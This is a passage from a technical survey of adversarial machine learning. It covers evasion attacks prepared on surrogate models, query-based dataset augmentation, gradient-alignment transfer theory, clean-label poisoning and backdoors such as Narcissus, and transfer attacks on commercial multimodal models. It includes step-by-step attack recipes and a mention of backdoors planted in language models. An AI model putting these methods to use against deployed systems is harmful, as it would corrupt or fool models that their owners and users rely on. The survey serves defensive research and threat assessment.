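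Kravchik and colleagues argue that duplicate sensors guard against faults rather than attacks, because sensors that measure the same thing usually share a location, a level of protection and a supplier. An attacker who can tamper with one water-level sensor can often tamper with its backup. A flow meter in another part of the plant would be a better check, because the attacker would have to falsify the level and flow readings consistently.

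## Surrogate data: preparing an attack on a similar dataset

An attacker with surrogate data access has a dataset that resembles the target's but no hold on the target itself. Habler and colleagues describe how such an attacker evades a model in three steps:

1. Train a surrogate model on the similar data.
2. Use the surrogate's gradients to alter an input until the surrogate gets it wrong.
3. Send the altered input to the target.

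The attacker knows everything about the surrogate, so any white-box method works in the second step. The fast gradient sign method is one of the simplest. It moves every input value by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the surrogate's loss:

*x*\* = *x* + ε sgn(∇<sub>x</sub> c(F, *x*, *y*))

Here F is the surrogate, *y* is the correct label, c is the loss and ε is the size of the change. If the gradient for three pixels is (0.2, −0.7, 0.1) and ε is 0.3, the attacker brightens the first and third by 0.3 and darkens the second by 0.3.

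Habler and colleagues classify these attacks as "complete black-box", which they define as needing no access to the model. But they also list limited query access as a requirement, presumably because the attacker has to submit the finished input. One of the methods they cite sends the target model thousands of queries before submitting that input, so it depends on much more than a similar dataset.

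### Growing a small dataset with queries

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) introduced that method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Their attacker has only a small seed set of realistic inputs and can ask the target for its decision on any input. The attacker

1. queries the target for a label for each seed image
2. trains a surrogate on the labelled images
3. makes an altered copy of each image, moving every pixel by a small amount λ in the direction that raises the surrogate's score for that label
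4. queries the target for the labels of the copies, adds them to the dataset and trains the surrogate again
5. repeats steps 3 and 4.

If S<sub>ρ</sub> is the dataset after ρ rounds, then

S<sub>ρ+1</sub> = S<sub>ρ</sub> ∪ {*x* + λ sgn(J(*x*)) : *x* in S<sub>ρ</sub>}

where J(*x*) is the gradient of the surrogate's score for the label that the target gave *x*. Each round doubles the dataset, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

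The researchers tested this on MetaMind, an online service that trained a digit classifier on 50,000 images they uploaded. They could not see the resulting model, which was 94.97% accurate. They used two seed sets, one of other images from the same collection and one they drew on a laptop trackpad.

| Seed set | Surrogate's accuracy with the seed alone | After two rounds | After six rounds | Altered digits that MetaMind misclassified |
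|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 digits from the same collection | 24.86% | 65.38% | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 digits drawn by the researchers | 18.70% | 29.79% | 67.00% | 78.72% |

Guessing among ten digits gives 10% accuracy, so the seed data alone produced a poor surrogate, and most of the final accuracy came from the queries. But when Papernot and colleagues queried a target with random noise instead of realistic data, the surrogate failed to learn. The seed images gave the attacker realistic inputs to start from, and the queries showed how the target classified inputs around them.

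These figures don't show how much of the attack's success came from the queries, because a surrogate's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well its attacks transfer. In a traffic-sign test, attacks from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from surrogates with 71.42% accuracy.

The same method worked against digit classifiers that the researchers trained on Amazon's and Google's services. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reduces the number of queries by extending only a random selection of images in later rounds. With this and another refinement, 2,000 queries worked almost as well against Amazon's model as 6,400 had, causing it to misclassify 95.68% of the digits instead of 96.78%.

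All these results are a decade old and concern small images, mostly of handwritten digits. The changes were also large, up to 30% of the brightness range per pixel, although people could still read the digits.

### Why attacks transfer

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) studies attackers who have similar data and send no queries. The paper traces transfer to the alignment between the surrogate's and the target's gradients, the size of the target's gradient, and the variability of the surrogate's loss.

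Let *g* be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and *ĝ* the surrogate's. The attacker can't see *g*, so they move the input a distance ε in the direction of *ĝ*. For a small change, or a model that responds smoothly, the target's loss rises by about

ε × ‖*g*‖ × R, where R = (*ĝ* · *g*) / (‖*ĝ*‖ ‖*g*‖)

R, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they are more than 90 degrees apart.

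Suppose a malware detector uses two features, and its gradient on a malicious file is (3, 4), which has size 5. The attacker can move the file a distance of 1. The table shows the results for five surrogates.

| Surrogate's gradient | Change to the file | Alignment R | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 |
| (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 |
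| (4, −3) | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | (0, −1) | −0.8 | −4 |

If the loss has to rise by 4 before the detector passes the file, the first two surrogates are good enough. With the third, the attacker would have to move the file by 4/3. With the last, the attacker's change makes the file look more malicious.

The increase in loss depends on the size of the target's gradient but not on the size of the surrogate's. Against a detector with the gradient (0.6, 0.8), which has size 1, the second surrogate's alignment is still 0.96, but its attack raises the loss by only 0.96.

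Variability measures how much the surrogate's loss at an attack point would change if the attacker had trained on a different sample of similar data:

V = average of ℓ² − (average of ℓ)²

where ℓ is the loss at that point and the averages are over surrogates trained on different samples. If three surrogates all give a loss of 2, V is 0. If they give 0, 2 and 4, V is 2.67, and an attack that looks strong on the third surrogate may owe its success to a quirk of one sample. An attacker can estimate V by dividing up their own data, whereas measuring alignment requires the target's gradient.

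Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on models that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on up to 5,900 others. Alignment correlated strongly (0.91) with transfer, measured as the error from transferred attacks divided by the error from direct ones.

The choice of surrogate mattered more than the amount of data. The table compares two linear support vector machines as surrogates. One was strongly regularised, which means training penalised large weights to keep the model simple. The figures are average errors across 12 targets under attack, compared with 1% to 3% without an attack.

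| Surrogate | Trained on 1,180 images | Trained on 5,900 images |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly regularised | 64% | 69% |
| Weakly regularised | 41% | 22% |

Attacks of the same size prepared directly on the targets caused error rates of 66% to 100%. An attacker with a simple surrogate and a fifth of the data therefore caused error rates fairly close to those caused by an attacker who knew the target completely.

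The researchers also attacked Android malware detectors trained on the DREBIN data, adding up to 30 features to each malicious app. Attacks prepared on the strongly regularised surrogate evaded detection 62% of the time on average, but only 11% against random forests. The attack changed so few features that most of a forest's trees were probably unaffected. In both experiments the attacker knew which features the target used. For images these are the pixels, but a malware author with a folder of similar programs would not necessarily know which features a detector uses.

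### Poisoning with a surrogate

An attacker can use surrogate data to work out what poison to write, but needs another level of access to write it into the target's dataset. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning, credits Nelson and colleagues with the idea of preparing poison on a dataset sampled from the same distribution as the target's.

In Muñoz-González and colleagues' version, the attacker splits the surrogate dataset in two, trains on one part together with the candidate poison, and measures the damage on the other. This lets the attacker solve the two-level problem described earlier without seeing the real training set. The resulting poisoned points are still on the attacker's own computer, so Habler and colleagues require write access to the target's training data for this attack.

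Poison can fail to transfer between models even when the attacker has the target's real training set, as experiments by Muñoz-González and colleagues showed. In one test, they added 10 poisoned digits to 1,000 clean ones. Poison prepared on a logistic regression model had no effect on a convolutional neural network, and poison prepared on the network did no more harm to the logistic model than random label flips did. The network was hard to poison even with examples prepared on the network itself, so poor transfer explains only part of these results.

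Demontis and colleagues used much more poison and found that attacks partly transferred. When poisoned points made up 20% of the training set, attacks prepared on surrogates raised the targets' average error from 3–5% to 6–17%, depending on the surrogate, while direct attacks raised it to 9–37%. The best surrogates for poisoning were generally about as strongly regularised as the target, whereas for evasion a simple surrogate worked well against most targets. A poisoner therefore benefits from knowing things about the target's training that can't be learned from similar data. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* adds that poison can also transfer when the attacker has limited knowledge of the target's features, though less effectively.

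Backdoors need far fewer poisoned examples. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, planted one with public data and examples of a single class. Their attacker

1. trains a surrogate on public images that share no classes with the target's training set
2. trains it a little further on examples of the class that the backdoor should produce, such as birds
3. finds one faint pattern that makes the surrogate more confident that these examples are birds
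4. adds the pattern to a few bird images, which keep their correct label, and supplies them to the victim
5. adds a stronger version of the pattern to any image that the trained model should call a bird.

The pattern in the third step is

δ\* = the δ that minimises the sum of L(f(*x* + δ), *t*) over the examples *x* of class *t*

where f is the surrogate and L its loss, and δ can change each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 255. Earlier clean-label attacks mostly used arbitrary patterns, which a model has little reason to notice when the image already looks like a bird. This pattern strengthens the features that the surrogate associates with birds, so it depends less on where the boundaries with other classes lie.

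| Target's training data | Public data for the surrogate | Poisoned images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | Tiny-ImageNet | 25 of 50,000 | 97.36% |
| PubFig, faces | CelebA | 3 of 12,454 | 99.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | Caltech-256 | 50 of 100,000 | 85.81% |

On CIFAR-10, a surrogate trained only on the public images still gave a success rate of 85.88%. But the attacker needs some examples of the target class to poison.

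Zeng and colleagues' attacker combines three kinds of access. The attacker derives the pattern from surrogate data, then gets poisoned images into the training set by supplying raw records, as a user who submits photographs of their own face might be able to do. The attacker then activates the backdoor by controlling a live input. Without the poisoned images, the attacker has only a pattern that might or might not work as an ordinary evasion attack.

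### Transfer to current models

Recent work on transfer has focused on multimodal models, which accept both images and text. The attacker usually tries to make a commercial model describe one image as if it were another, without knowing the model's training data or architecture.

Such an attacker may not need a dataset, since a downloaded model can replace both the surrogate data and the training step. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) prepared its images on several public copies of CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. The 2022 definition of surrogate data access doesn't cover this case, because the attacker has a model and no dataset.

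Success rates are high. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested 1,000 pairs of images on each of five models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and three versions of GPT-5.6). Its attack succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier method. On one version of GPT-5.6, the rate rose from 25.0% to 55.7%, so a model that resists existing attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones.

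Newer models aren't necessarily safer. The attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded 69.20% of the time against Claude 4.6 and 76.50% against Claude 4.7.

Some attacks work under ordinary conditions. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) submitted altered images through the normal browser interfaces of GPT, Gemini and Claude models. In one example, all three described a panda as a dog. In another, an altered image of a bird only shifted the descriptions towards metallic or scissor-like features. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack works. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a screenshot of an altered image still misled a reverse image search, so the attack doesn't depend on exact pixel values. The changes are sometimes visible. One altered image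 contained a figure resembling Elon Musk with a cigarette, along with legible fragments of words.

Text attacks have transferred less well. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), the best transferred attack succeeded 46.67% of the time against GPT-4.1 but only 18.67% against GPT-5, against which earlier methods never succeeded. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that attacks on a model's input data transfer, while attacks on its internal representations do not. Attacks can also transfer poorly to physical systems. For example, the altered road signs mostly failed against commercial cars.

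Comparisons between these figures need care. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that evaluations were often unsystematic and sometimes unfair, which made progress hard to judge. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) warns that its success rates apply to the models and settings it tested, and that repeating a test after a provider's update can give different results.

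### Defending against an attack prepared elsewhere

A defender can cut off an intruder's access to a training set, but can't revoke a surrogate model or observe its use, because the attacker trains it and tests attacks on it in private. If the attacker prepares an attack without querying the target model, the defender's first chance to detect it is when the adversarial input arrives.

Keeping the training data secret helps only a little, since the attacker in Demontis and colleagues' study did well with about a thousand similar images. Limiting queries hinders Papernot and colleagues' method, but colluding users can split the queries among their accounts, and an attacker with enough data of their own doesn't need to query the model.

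Hiding a target model's gradients doesn't protect it from attacks prepared on a surrogate. Defensive distillation trains a model so that its gradients are very small near the training examples. Papernot and colleagues found that this stopped the fast gradient sign method when applied directly to the protected model. Surrogate attacks still succeeded, because the surrogate had useful gradients and the target still made mistakes a little further from the original input.

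Papernot and colleagues measured how often attacks fooled a digit classifier after adversarial training, which adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. This training gave real protection if the alterations were large enough.

| Size of changes used in training | Size of changes in the attack | Prepared on the target | Prepared on a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
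| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

After training on small changes, the model looked much safer in a white-box test than it was against a transferred attack, so a defender who runs only white-box tests could miss the more serious threat.

A simpler target is also harder to attack, because it tends to have smaller gradients. In Demontis and colleagues' digit experiment, small direct attacks caused an error rate of 96% on a weakly regularised support vector machine and 19% on a strongly regularised one. But a simpler target mainly forces the attacker to make larger changes. When the permitted change was twice as large, attacks transferred from the strongly regularised surrogate caused error rates of 80% on the weakly regularised type of target and 70% on the strongly regularised type. Too much regularisation also makes a model less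 accurate on ordinary inputs.

A defender could combine different types of model, since an attack that fools one may fail on another. The random forests would have caught most of the altered Android apps. But on digits, attacks prepared on the same kind of surrogate raised the forests' error to over 50%, so the defender would have to test the combination on their own task.

Defenders have more options against poisoning, because the attacker still has to get data into the training set. They can check who supplied each record, limit how much any one person contributes and filter what arrives. But Zeng and colleagues' attack needed only 25 images on CIFAR-10. Even that is more than Levine and Feizi's voting scheme could handle, since for half of the test images it could guarantee protection against no more than nine changes. A filter that looked for fine-grained visual noise detected the attack's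 original patterns, but when Zeng and colleagues restricted the surrogate's search to smoother patterns, these got past it.

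## What more access is worth: experiments and theory

Success rates from different papers don't show how much a level of access is worth, because the papers test attacks on different targets and allow different changes. A fair comparison keeps the target fixed and varies only what the attacker knows or can change. Few studies do this, and most of those vary the attacker's knowledge more than its write access.

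### Evading a deployed PDF detector

In their 2014 case study *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, an online detector that scores how likely a PDF file is to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest with 1,000 trees and 202 features. Its developers had published the algorithm, descriptions of 135 of the features, and a list identifying their 10,000 training files. Šrndić and Laskov could download nearly all of those files.

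The researchers altered malicious files by inserting text in a gap that PDF readers skip. PDFrate searched the whole file as raw text, so the insertions changed its features without affecting what the file did. They could set 35 features freely and increase another 33.

The experiments used two attacks. In the mimicry attack, the attacker gave a malicious file the feature values of a harmless one, repeated this with 30 harmless files, and submitted the version that did best against the attacker's own model. In the gradient attack, the attacker trained a support vector machine as a surrogate and followed its gradient towards a benign verdict, while staying close to real harmless files.

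Almost all of the 100 malicious test files originally scored 100%. The table shows how much each additional piece of knowledge lowered the median score after an attack.

| Knowledge added | Already known | Attack | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Features | Mimicry | 42% | 37% |
| Training data | Features and algorithm | Mimicry | 37% | 28% |
| Training data | Features | Gradient | 34% | 29% |

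Attackers who knew only the features lowered the score by 58 to 66 points. The training data was the most valuable addition, but it lowered the score by only another 5 to 9. Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowledge of the features matters most. They are probably right, but every attacker in the study had that knowledge. The larger drop is therefore the difference between an attack and no attack, and it doesn't show how an attacker without the features would have done.

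Having the exact training data also let the attackers predict how PDFrate would score their altered files. When they trained their own copy of the random forest on substitute files, it gave the altered files a median score of 18%, but PDFrate gave them 37%. When they used the real training files, the two scores were 29% and 28%. Accurate predictions matter to an attacker who can't test a file on the target before using it.

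The support vector machine trained on the substitute files was a poor surrogate. It was only 61% accurate on PDFrate's training files, and it classified more than a quarter of the unaltered malicious test files as benign. The attack prepared with it still came within five points of the one prepared on the real data.

### Restricting one kind of knowledge at a time

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials form the name FAIL:

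- **Features**: which features the attacker can read
- **Algorithm**: how much they know about the learning method
- **Instances**: which training examples they have
- **Leverage**: which features they can change.

The framework separates reading a feature from writing to it. For example, an attacker may know that a detector uses a file's reputation score but be unable to change that score.

The researchers restricted each dimension in turn for two attacks. One was an existing evasion attack on a classifier of handwritten digits. The other was StingRay, their own clean-label poisoning attack, which makes a model misclassify one chosen target. To get a malicious app past a detector, for example, the StingRay attacker

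1. trains a surrogate on whatever data they have
2. finds harmless apps that resemble the target
3. copies a few of the target's features, such as permissions, into each one
4. discards any altered app that would noticeably harm the surrogate's general accuracy
5. adds more altered apps until the surrogate passes the target or a limit is reached
6. releases the apps and waits for the detector's owner to train on them.

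Suciu and colleagues built thousands of these altered apps and submitted them to VirusTotal to check their labels. When VirusTotal still labeled the original app benign, it also labeled the altered version benign 89% of the time.

The next table shows how often the attacks fooled the target. The StingRay figures include only attacks that had also worked on the surrogate, since the attacker would have abandoned the rest. The researchers left out step 4 for this comparison.

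| Attacker's limitation | Evasion, digits | StingRay, photographs | StingRay, Android malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Sees 20–39% of the features | 3% | 63% | 3% |
| Sees 60–66% of the features | 7% | 71% | 12% |
| Uses a different network or training method | 10–20% | 65–67% | 33–35% |
| Has only part of the training set | 18% | 68% | 27% |
| Has partly or wholly different data | 18–19% | 62–69% | 21–29% |
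| Can change only some features | 4–80% | 70–78% | 32% |

The image percentages evidently refer to the share of pixels the attacker could still see, although the paper's text describes them as the share hidden. Cropping six pixels from every side of a 28-by-28 digit leaves 33% of the image.

Hiding features was the most effective restriction in the malware test, and it also gave the attacker false confidence. With access to a fifth of the features, StingRay fooled the attacker's surrogate model 79% of the time but the real detector only 3% of the time. Suciu and colleagues therefore recommend secret features, and features that attackers can't easily change, as a promising defence.

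Keeping features secret helps the defender less when the attacker can send queries. DroidBreaker, described earlier, evaded the same kind of malware detector 94% of the time using only the detector's scores.

None of the restrictions had a clear effect on the photograph classifier. With 100 target images, the standard error of each rate is about 4.6 percentage points, so chance could explain most of the differences in that column. The attacker also had unusually strong write access, and someone with that much control may not need to know the network well. The attacker fed poisoned images to an already trained network, in batches where they made up an eighth, a half or all of the images, and the researchers used whichever share worked best.

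The evasion results probably overstate the value of the exact training data. The attacker with no limitations had the same 80% success rate on their own model and on the target, which suggests they were the same model. The attacker with 70% of the training images had to train a separate model. Some of the fall to 18% therefore comes from building the attack on a different model, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the missing images.

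A further test varied write access. The target was a random forest that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, partly from blacklists of suspicious internet addresses. The attackers could poison it only by falsifying blacklist entries. Although all of them knew the system completely, those who could influence more of the features derived from the blacklists succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 5% for those who could influence fewer.

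### Poisoning attacks under common conditions

In the comparison mentioned earlier, Schwarzschild and colleagues first reproduced four attacks in conditions close to those of the original papers. They then tested all four on the same transfer-learning task, where the attacks succeeded much less often. The developer trained the last layer on 2,500 photographs, and the attacker could poison 25 of them, changing each pixel by at most 8 on a scale of 255. Each result covers 100 trials with randomly chosen targets.

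The attacker always prepared the poison on one network. The developer used that network in the white-box test and one of two others in the black-box test. The attacker had the same write access in both tests.

| Attack | Original conditions | Common task, white-box | Common task, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% |
| Bullseye polytope | Not reproduced | 85% | 8.5% |
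| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% |

The polytope attacks resemble feature collision but use several poisoned images together, so that the target's internal features lie among theirs. Bullseye polytope succeeded ten times as often when the attacker knew the network. On a second dataset, its success rate fell from 100% to 10.5% without that knowledge. The backdoors did badly in both tests, so their results show little about how much the knowledge helps.

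Success was lower still when the developer trained a whole network from scratch with 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. The attacks in the table succeeded less than 3% of the time. Another attack, Witches' Brew, reached 26%.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that when they kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, success rates changed without a consistent trend. A study that compares levels of access should therefore fix both the number of poisoned examples and the size of the dataset, rather than only the poisoned percentage.

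### How much error an attacker can force

Experiments show what particular attacks achieve, while learning theory concerns how much error an adversary could force on even the best learner. The main results are about a learner that tries to recover a true rule for labelling inputs from examples, some of which are corrupted. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard models. Kearns and Li proved the limit for malicious noise, and Bshouty and colleagues proved the limit for nasty noise.

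Let η be the corruption rate. The last column uses a rate of 10%.

| Model | How examples become corrupted | Unavoidable error | Error if η = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label noise | Chance flips each label with probability η, where η is below 1/2 | 0 | 0% |
| Malicious noise | Chance selects each example with probability η, and the adversary replaces the selected ones with anything | η / (1 − η) | 11.1% |
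| Nasty noise | The adversary sees the whole dataset, chooses about a share η of the examples and replaces them with anything | 2η | 20% |

Random noise does no lasting harm because about 90% of the labels for any kind of input are still correct. With enough data, the learner can follow the majority.

The limit for nasty noise follows from an example. Suppose the learner knows that the true rule is one of two candidates, which disagree on 20% of inputs. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, about 200 come from this disputed region, all labeled by the true rule. The adversary flips 100 of those labels. Half of the disputed examples now support each rule, whichever one is true, so the learner can only guess. If it guesses wrong, it will misclassify 20% of future inputs.

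Under malicious noise, the adversary can't choose which 100 examples to replace. Suppose the rules disagree on 11.1% of inputs. Then about 100 of the 900 untouched examples fall where the rules disagree, and their labels support the true rule. The adversary replaces the other 100 examples with inputs from the same region, labeled according to the false rule, which again produces a tie.

These limits apply to deterministic learners and to the worst task for them. A learner that broke the tie with a coin toss would choose correctly half the time, halving its average error in this example.

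The adversary in the nasty-noise example changes only labels. Someone who can choose which labels to corrupt may therefore force as much error as someone who can also rewrite the inputs. A crowd worker who receives random items can't force that much error, because flipping a tenth of the labels at random leaves a correct majority everywhere, and a learner with enough data and computing power could still find the true rule. Under malicious noise, the adversary must also control the inputs to concentrate their examples where they matter.

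The formula η / (1 − η) is the ratio of corrupted examples to clean ones, so it also applies to an attacker who can only add data, such as by uploading files. In the nasty noise model, the attacker can overwrite chosen records. At a corruption rate of 10%, being able to overwrite records rather than only add them almost doubles the unavoidable error.

### Whether it helps to see the actual dataset

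Nasty noise gives the adversary two advantages, since they see the exact dataset and also choose which examples to overwrite. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, measured the value of the first advantage by comparing two adversaries:

- An adaptive adversary sees the sample and then corrupts up to a share η of it.
- An oblivious adversary knows the distribution the data comes from, but has to decide how to corrupt it before anyone draws the sample.

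In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) conjectured that adaptive and oblivious adversaries are about equally powerful, and proved it in two special cases. Blanc and Valiant later proved it for every type of corruption their framework covers, including changed labels, deleted records and arbitrary replacements.

The proof gives the defender a simple procedure. Suppose an algorithm works on *n* examples against the oblivious adversary. The defender collects a larger sample of *m* examples, picks *n* of them at random and runs the same algorithm. The adaptive adversary sees all *m* examples but doesn't know which ones the algorithm will use, so corruptions tailored to particular combinations of records mostly fail. A sufficient sample size is

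*m* = O(*n*⁴ (ln *d*)² / ε⁴)

Here *d* is the number of values any one record can have after corruption. With two possible labels and inputs that can't be changed, *d* is 2. ε is the largest permitted difference between the adversaries' best chances of causing any given result.

This equivalence is loose because it allows a large increase in the number of examples. For *n* = 100, *d* = 2 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 480 billion examples, ignoring a constant factor. Real tasks may need far fewer, but some do require a large increase.

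One such task is to estimate how many different values a source can produce, when all are equally likely. The estimate usually relies on how often values repeat. If there are a million possible values, a sample of 5,000 should contain about 12 matching pairs. An adaptive adversary, who sees the sample, can delete one record from each pair, about 0.24% of the data, and make the source look much more varied. An oblivious adversary can't know which values will repeat. Blanc and Valiant prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the sample size needed grows with the square root of the largest possible number of values against an oblivious adversary, and linearly with that number against an adaptive one.

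If a record can take infinitely many values, more data may not be enough to counter an adaptive adversary. Blanc and Valiant cite a later result showing that a learner can solve a certain task from a finite sample when an oblivious adversary adds data, but not when an adaptive one does.

The theorem also helps explain the gap between 11.1% and 20%. In the example with two rules, an oblivious adversary could force the same 20% error by deciding in advance to flip half the labels in the disputed region. The extra error therefore comes from overwriting the right examples, which the adversary can do without seeing the dataset.

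For a company worried about poisoning, the result suggests that keeping the exact training set secret offers limited protection in the long run. It doesn't make surrogate data equivalent to training data, for several reasons:

- Both adversaries can corrupt the same share of the data. An attacker who has only a surrogate dataset can't corrupt any of it.
- The oblivious adversary knows the distribution exactly, while a surrogate dataset is a finite sample that may come from a different one. The substitute PDF files show how large the mismatch can be.
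- The defender has to collect extra data and choose the subset at random after the attacker's last chance to write. A company that trains on everything it has gets no guarantee from this theorem.

The theorem also doesn't cover evasion, where transfer depends on other factors, such as the gradient alignment that Demontis and colleagues measured.

### Limits on the learner's computing power

The best learner in these results may have to try every possible rule, which usually takes far too long. Blanc, Huang and colleagues therefore asked what a learner can tolerate if it must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

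If an efficient learner has to work for every possible distribution of inputs, nasty noise is hardly worse than the older limits suggest. Given a learner with error *e* under malicious noise, the researchers construct one whose error under nasty noise at the same rate is at most

1.01 × (*e*(1 − η) + η)

With η = 10% and the best possible *e* of 11.1%, this gives 20.2%, almost exactly the unavoidable 20%.

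The result changes if the learner only has to work for one known distribution. There is then a task that an efficient learner can handle at some rate of malicious noise, but on which no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. Such tasks exist for any other ratio too. This result depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The tasks are built from cryptographic functions and error-correcting codes, so ordinary tasks may not show this gap.

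The gap between malicious and nasty noise is also much smaller for algorithms that ignore contradictions, meaning their output stays the same when someone adds two copies of an input with opposite labels. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at 10%, an efficient learner can tolerate nasty noise at any rate below 5%.

### Where the experiments and the theory differ

Poisoning can reduce a real learner's accuracy by much more than the theoretical minimum. In experiments by Koh and colleagues, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error on a spam dataset from 3% to 24%. The formula for an attacker who can only add data gives an unavoidable error of 3%. The formula assumes the best possible learner and unlimited data, whereas Koh and colleagues attacked particular classifiers trained on a limited number of emails. The unavoidable error therefore does not predict how much damage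 a company should expect.

These limits concern the average error on ordinary inputs, so they mostly don't cover backdoors or attacks on a single target. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in a language model made up 0.00016% of its training data, and the backdoor would barely change the model's average error on ordinary text. Certificates against label flips come closer to covering such attacks because they apply to individual predictions.

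The experiments and the theory also differ in which knowledge the attacker lacks. The attackers who did worst in the tests by Suciu and colleagues and by Schwarzschild and colleagues didn't know the target's features or network. Blanc and Valiant's oblivious adversary can tailor the corruption to both the distribution and the algorithm, and lacks only the sample. The closest experimental match is the StingRay attacker who had none of the malware detector's training apps, but had about half as many other apps from the same source. That attacker succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 50% for the attacker with complete knowledge. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the detector trained on all its data, and StingRay relies on particular training examples close to its target.

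Attackers also have limited computing power and imperfect methods. In theory, more information can't hurt, because an attacker can ignore it. But in the photograph test, StingRay succeeded 69% of the time with 45,000 images that only partly matched the training set and 62% with 50,000. The difference could be chance, but Suciu and colleagues suspect that the larger set led the attacker to build poison from images the target had never seen. Better methods can also get more from the same access. In the white-box test by Schwarzschild and colleagues, where attackers knew the same network and could alter the same number of images, feature collision succeeded 22% of the time and Bullseye polytope 85%.

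## How hard each level is to obtain, and how risk scores use it

Experiments can show what an attacker gains from a level of access, but not how likely an attacker is to get it. A company needs to estimate both to decide which attack to defend against first. In 2021, Bitton and colleagues asked eight experts in cybersecurity and adversarial machine learning how hard each kind of access is to obtain, and used their answers to score the severity of attacks.

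### Comparing capabilities two at a time

The experts answered a questionnaire based on the analytic hierarchy process, a method that turns pairwise comparisons into a set of weights. For each pair of capabilities, such as surrogate data access and sensor data access, they judged which is harder for an attacker to obtain and by how much, on a nine-level scale. They compared only items in the same group, which reduced the number of comparisons. For example, 11 capabilities form 55 pairs, but splitting them into groups of five and six leaves 25 pairs, plus one comparison between the groups.

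Suppose an expert says training data is three times as hard to get as raw data, and raw data twice as hard as sensor data. Training data should then be six times as hard to get as sensor data. If the expert agrees, the weights for training, raw and sensor data are in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, or 67%, 22% and 11%. If the expert instead says sensor data is harder to get than training data, the three answers are contradictory. The method measures such contradictions with a consistency ratio, and the experts had to revise their answers until the ratio fell below 0.1.

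The eight experts largely agreed with one another, though they could all be wrong in the same way. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.75. This is equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.71 between pairs of experts.

They judged the deployed model file the hardest to obtain. They also considered training data, labels, validation data and the model's predictions hard to obtain, and surrogate data and sensor data easy. In their view, knowing something about the data or the model was easier than getting access to it.

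The 2021 definitions don't separate reading from writing, so some experts may have judged how hard it is to copy a training set while others judged how hard it is to alter one. The ranking is also the same for all systems. Labels in a hospital's database may be hard for an outsider to reach, but crowd workers already have label access.

### From difficulty to severity

The severity score combines what the attacker needs with the attack's impact, its complexity and how well it performs. The experts gave the attacker's requirements the most weight, and harder requirements lower the score. These are some of the results:

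| Attack | Severity |
|---|---|
| Copying the model by querying it | 8.0 |
| Evasion using only the model's decisions | 7.9 |
| Evasion using the model's scores | 7.6 |
| Evasion prepared on the target's own training data | 7.6 |
| Evasion prepared on surrogate data | 7.1 |
| White-box evasion | 6.9 |
| Poisoning prepared on surrogate data | 6.3–6.8 |
| White-box poisoning | 5.6 |

Poisoning scores low because the attacker needs write access to the training set. The white-box version also requires full knowledge of the system. In decision-based evasion, the attacker only has to know roughly what the model does and be able to send it inputs.

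The two scores for evasion attacks prepared on a dataset look wrong. Bitton and colleagues write that the version using surrogate data is among the most severe attacks, but in their table it scores lower than the version that needs the target's actual training data. Since the experts thought surrogate data was much easier to get, its score should be higher.

The two numbers may be in the wrong rows. Another possible cause is how the analysis records each attack's requirements. It lists surrogate data as something the attacker has access to, but training data only as something the attacker knows, and it rates knowledge as easier to obtain than access. In practice, an attacker needs access to data to train a model on it.

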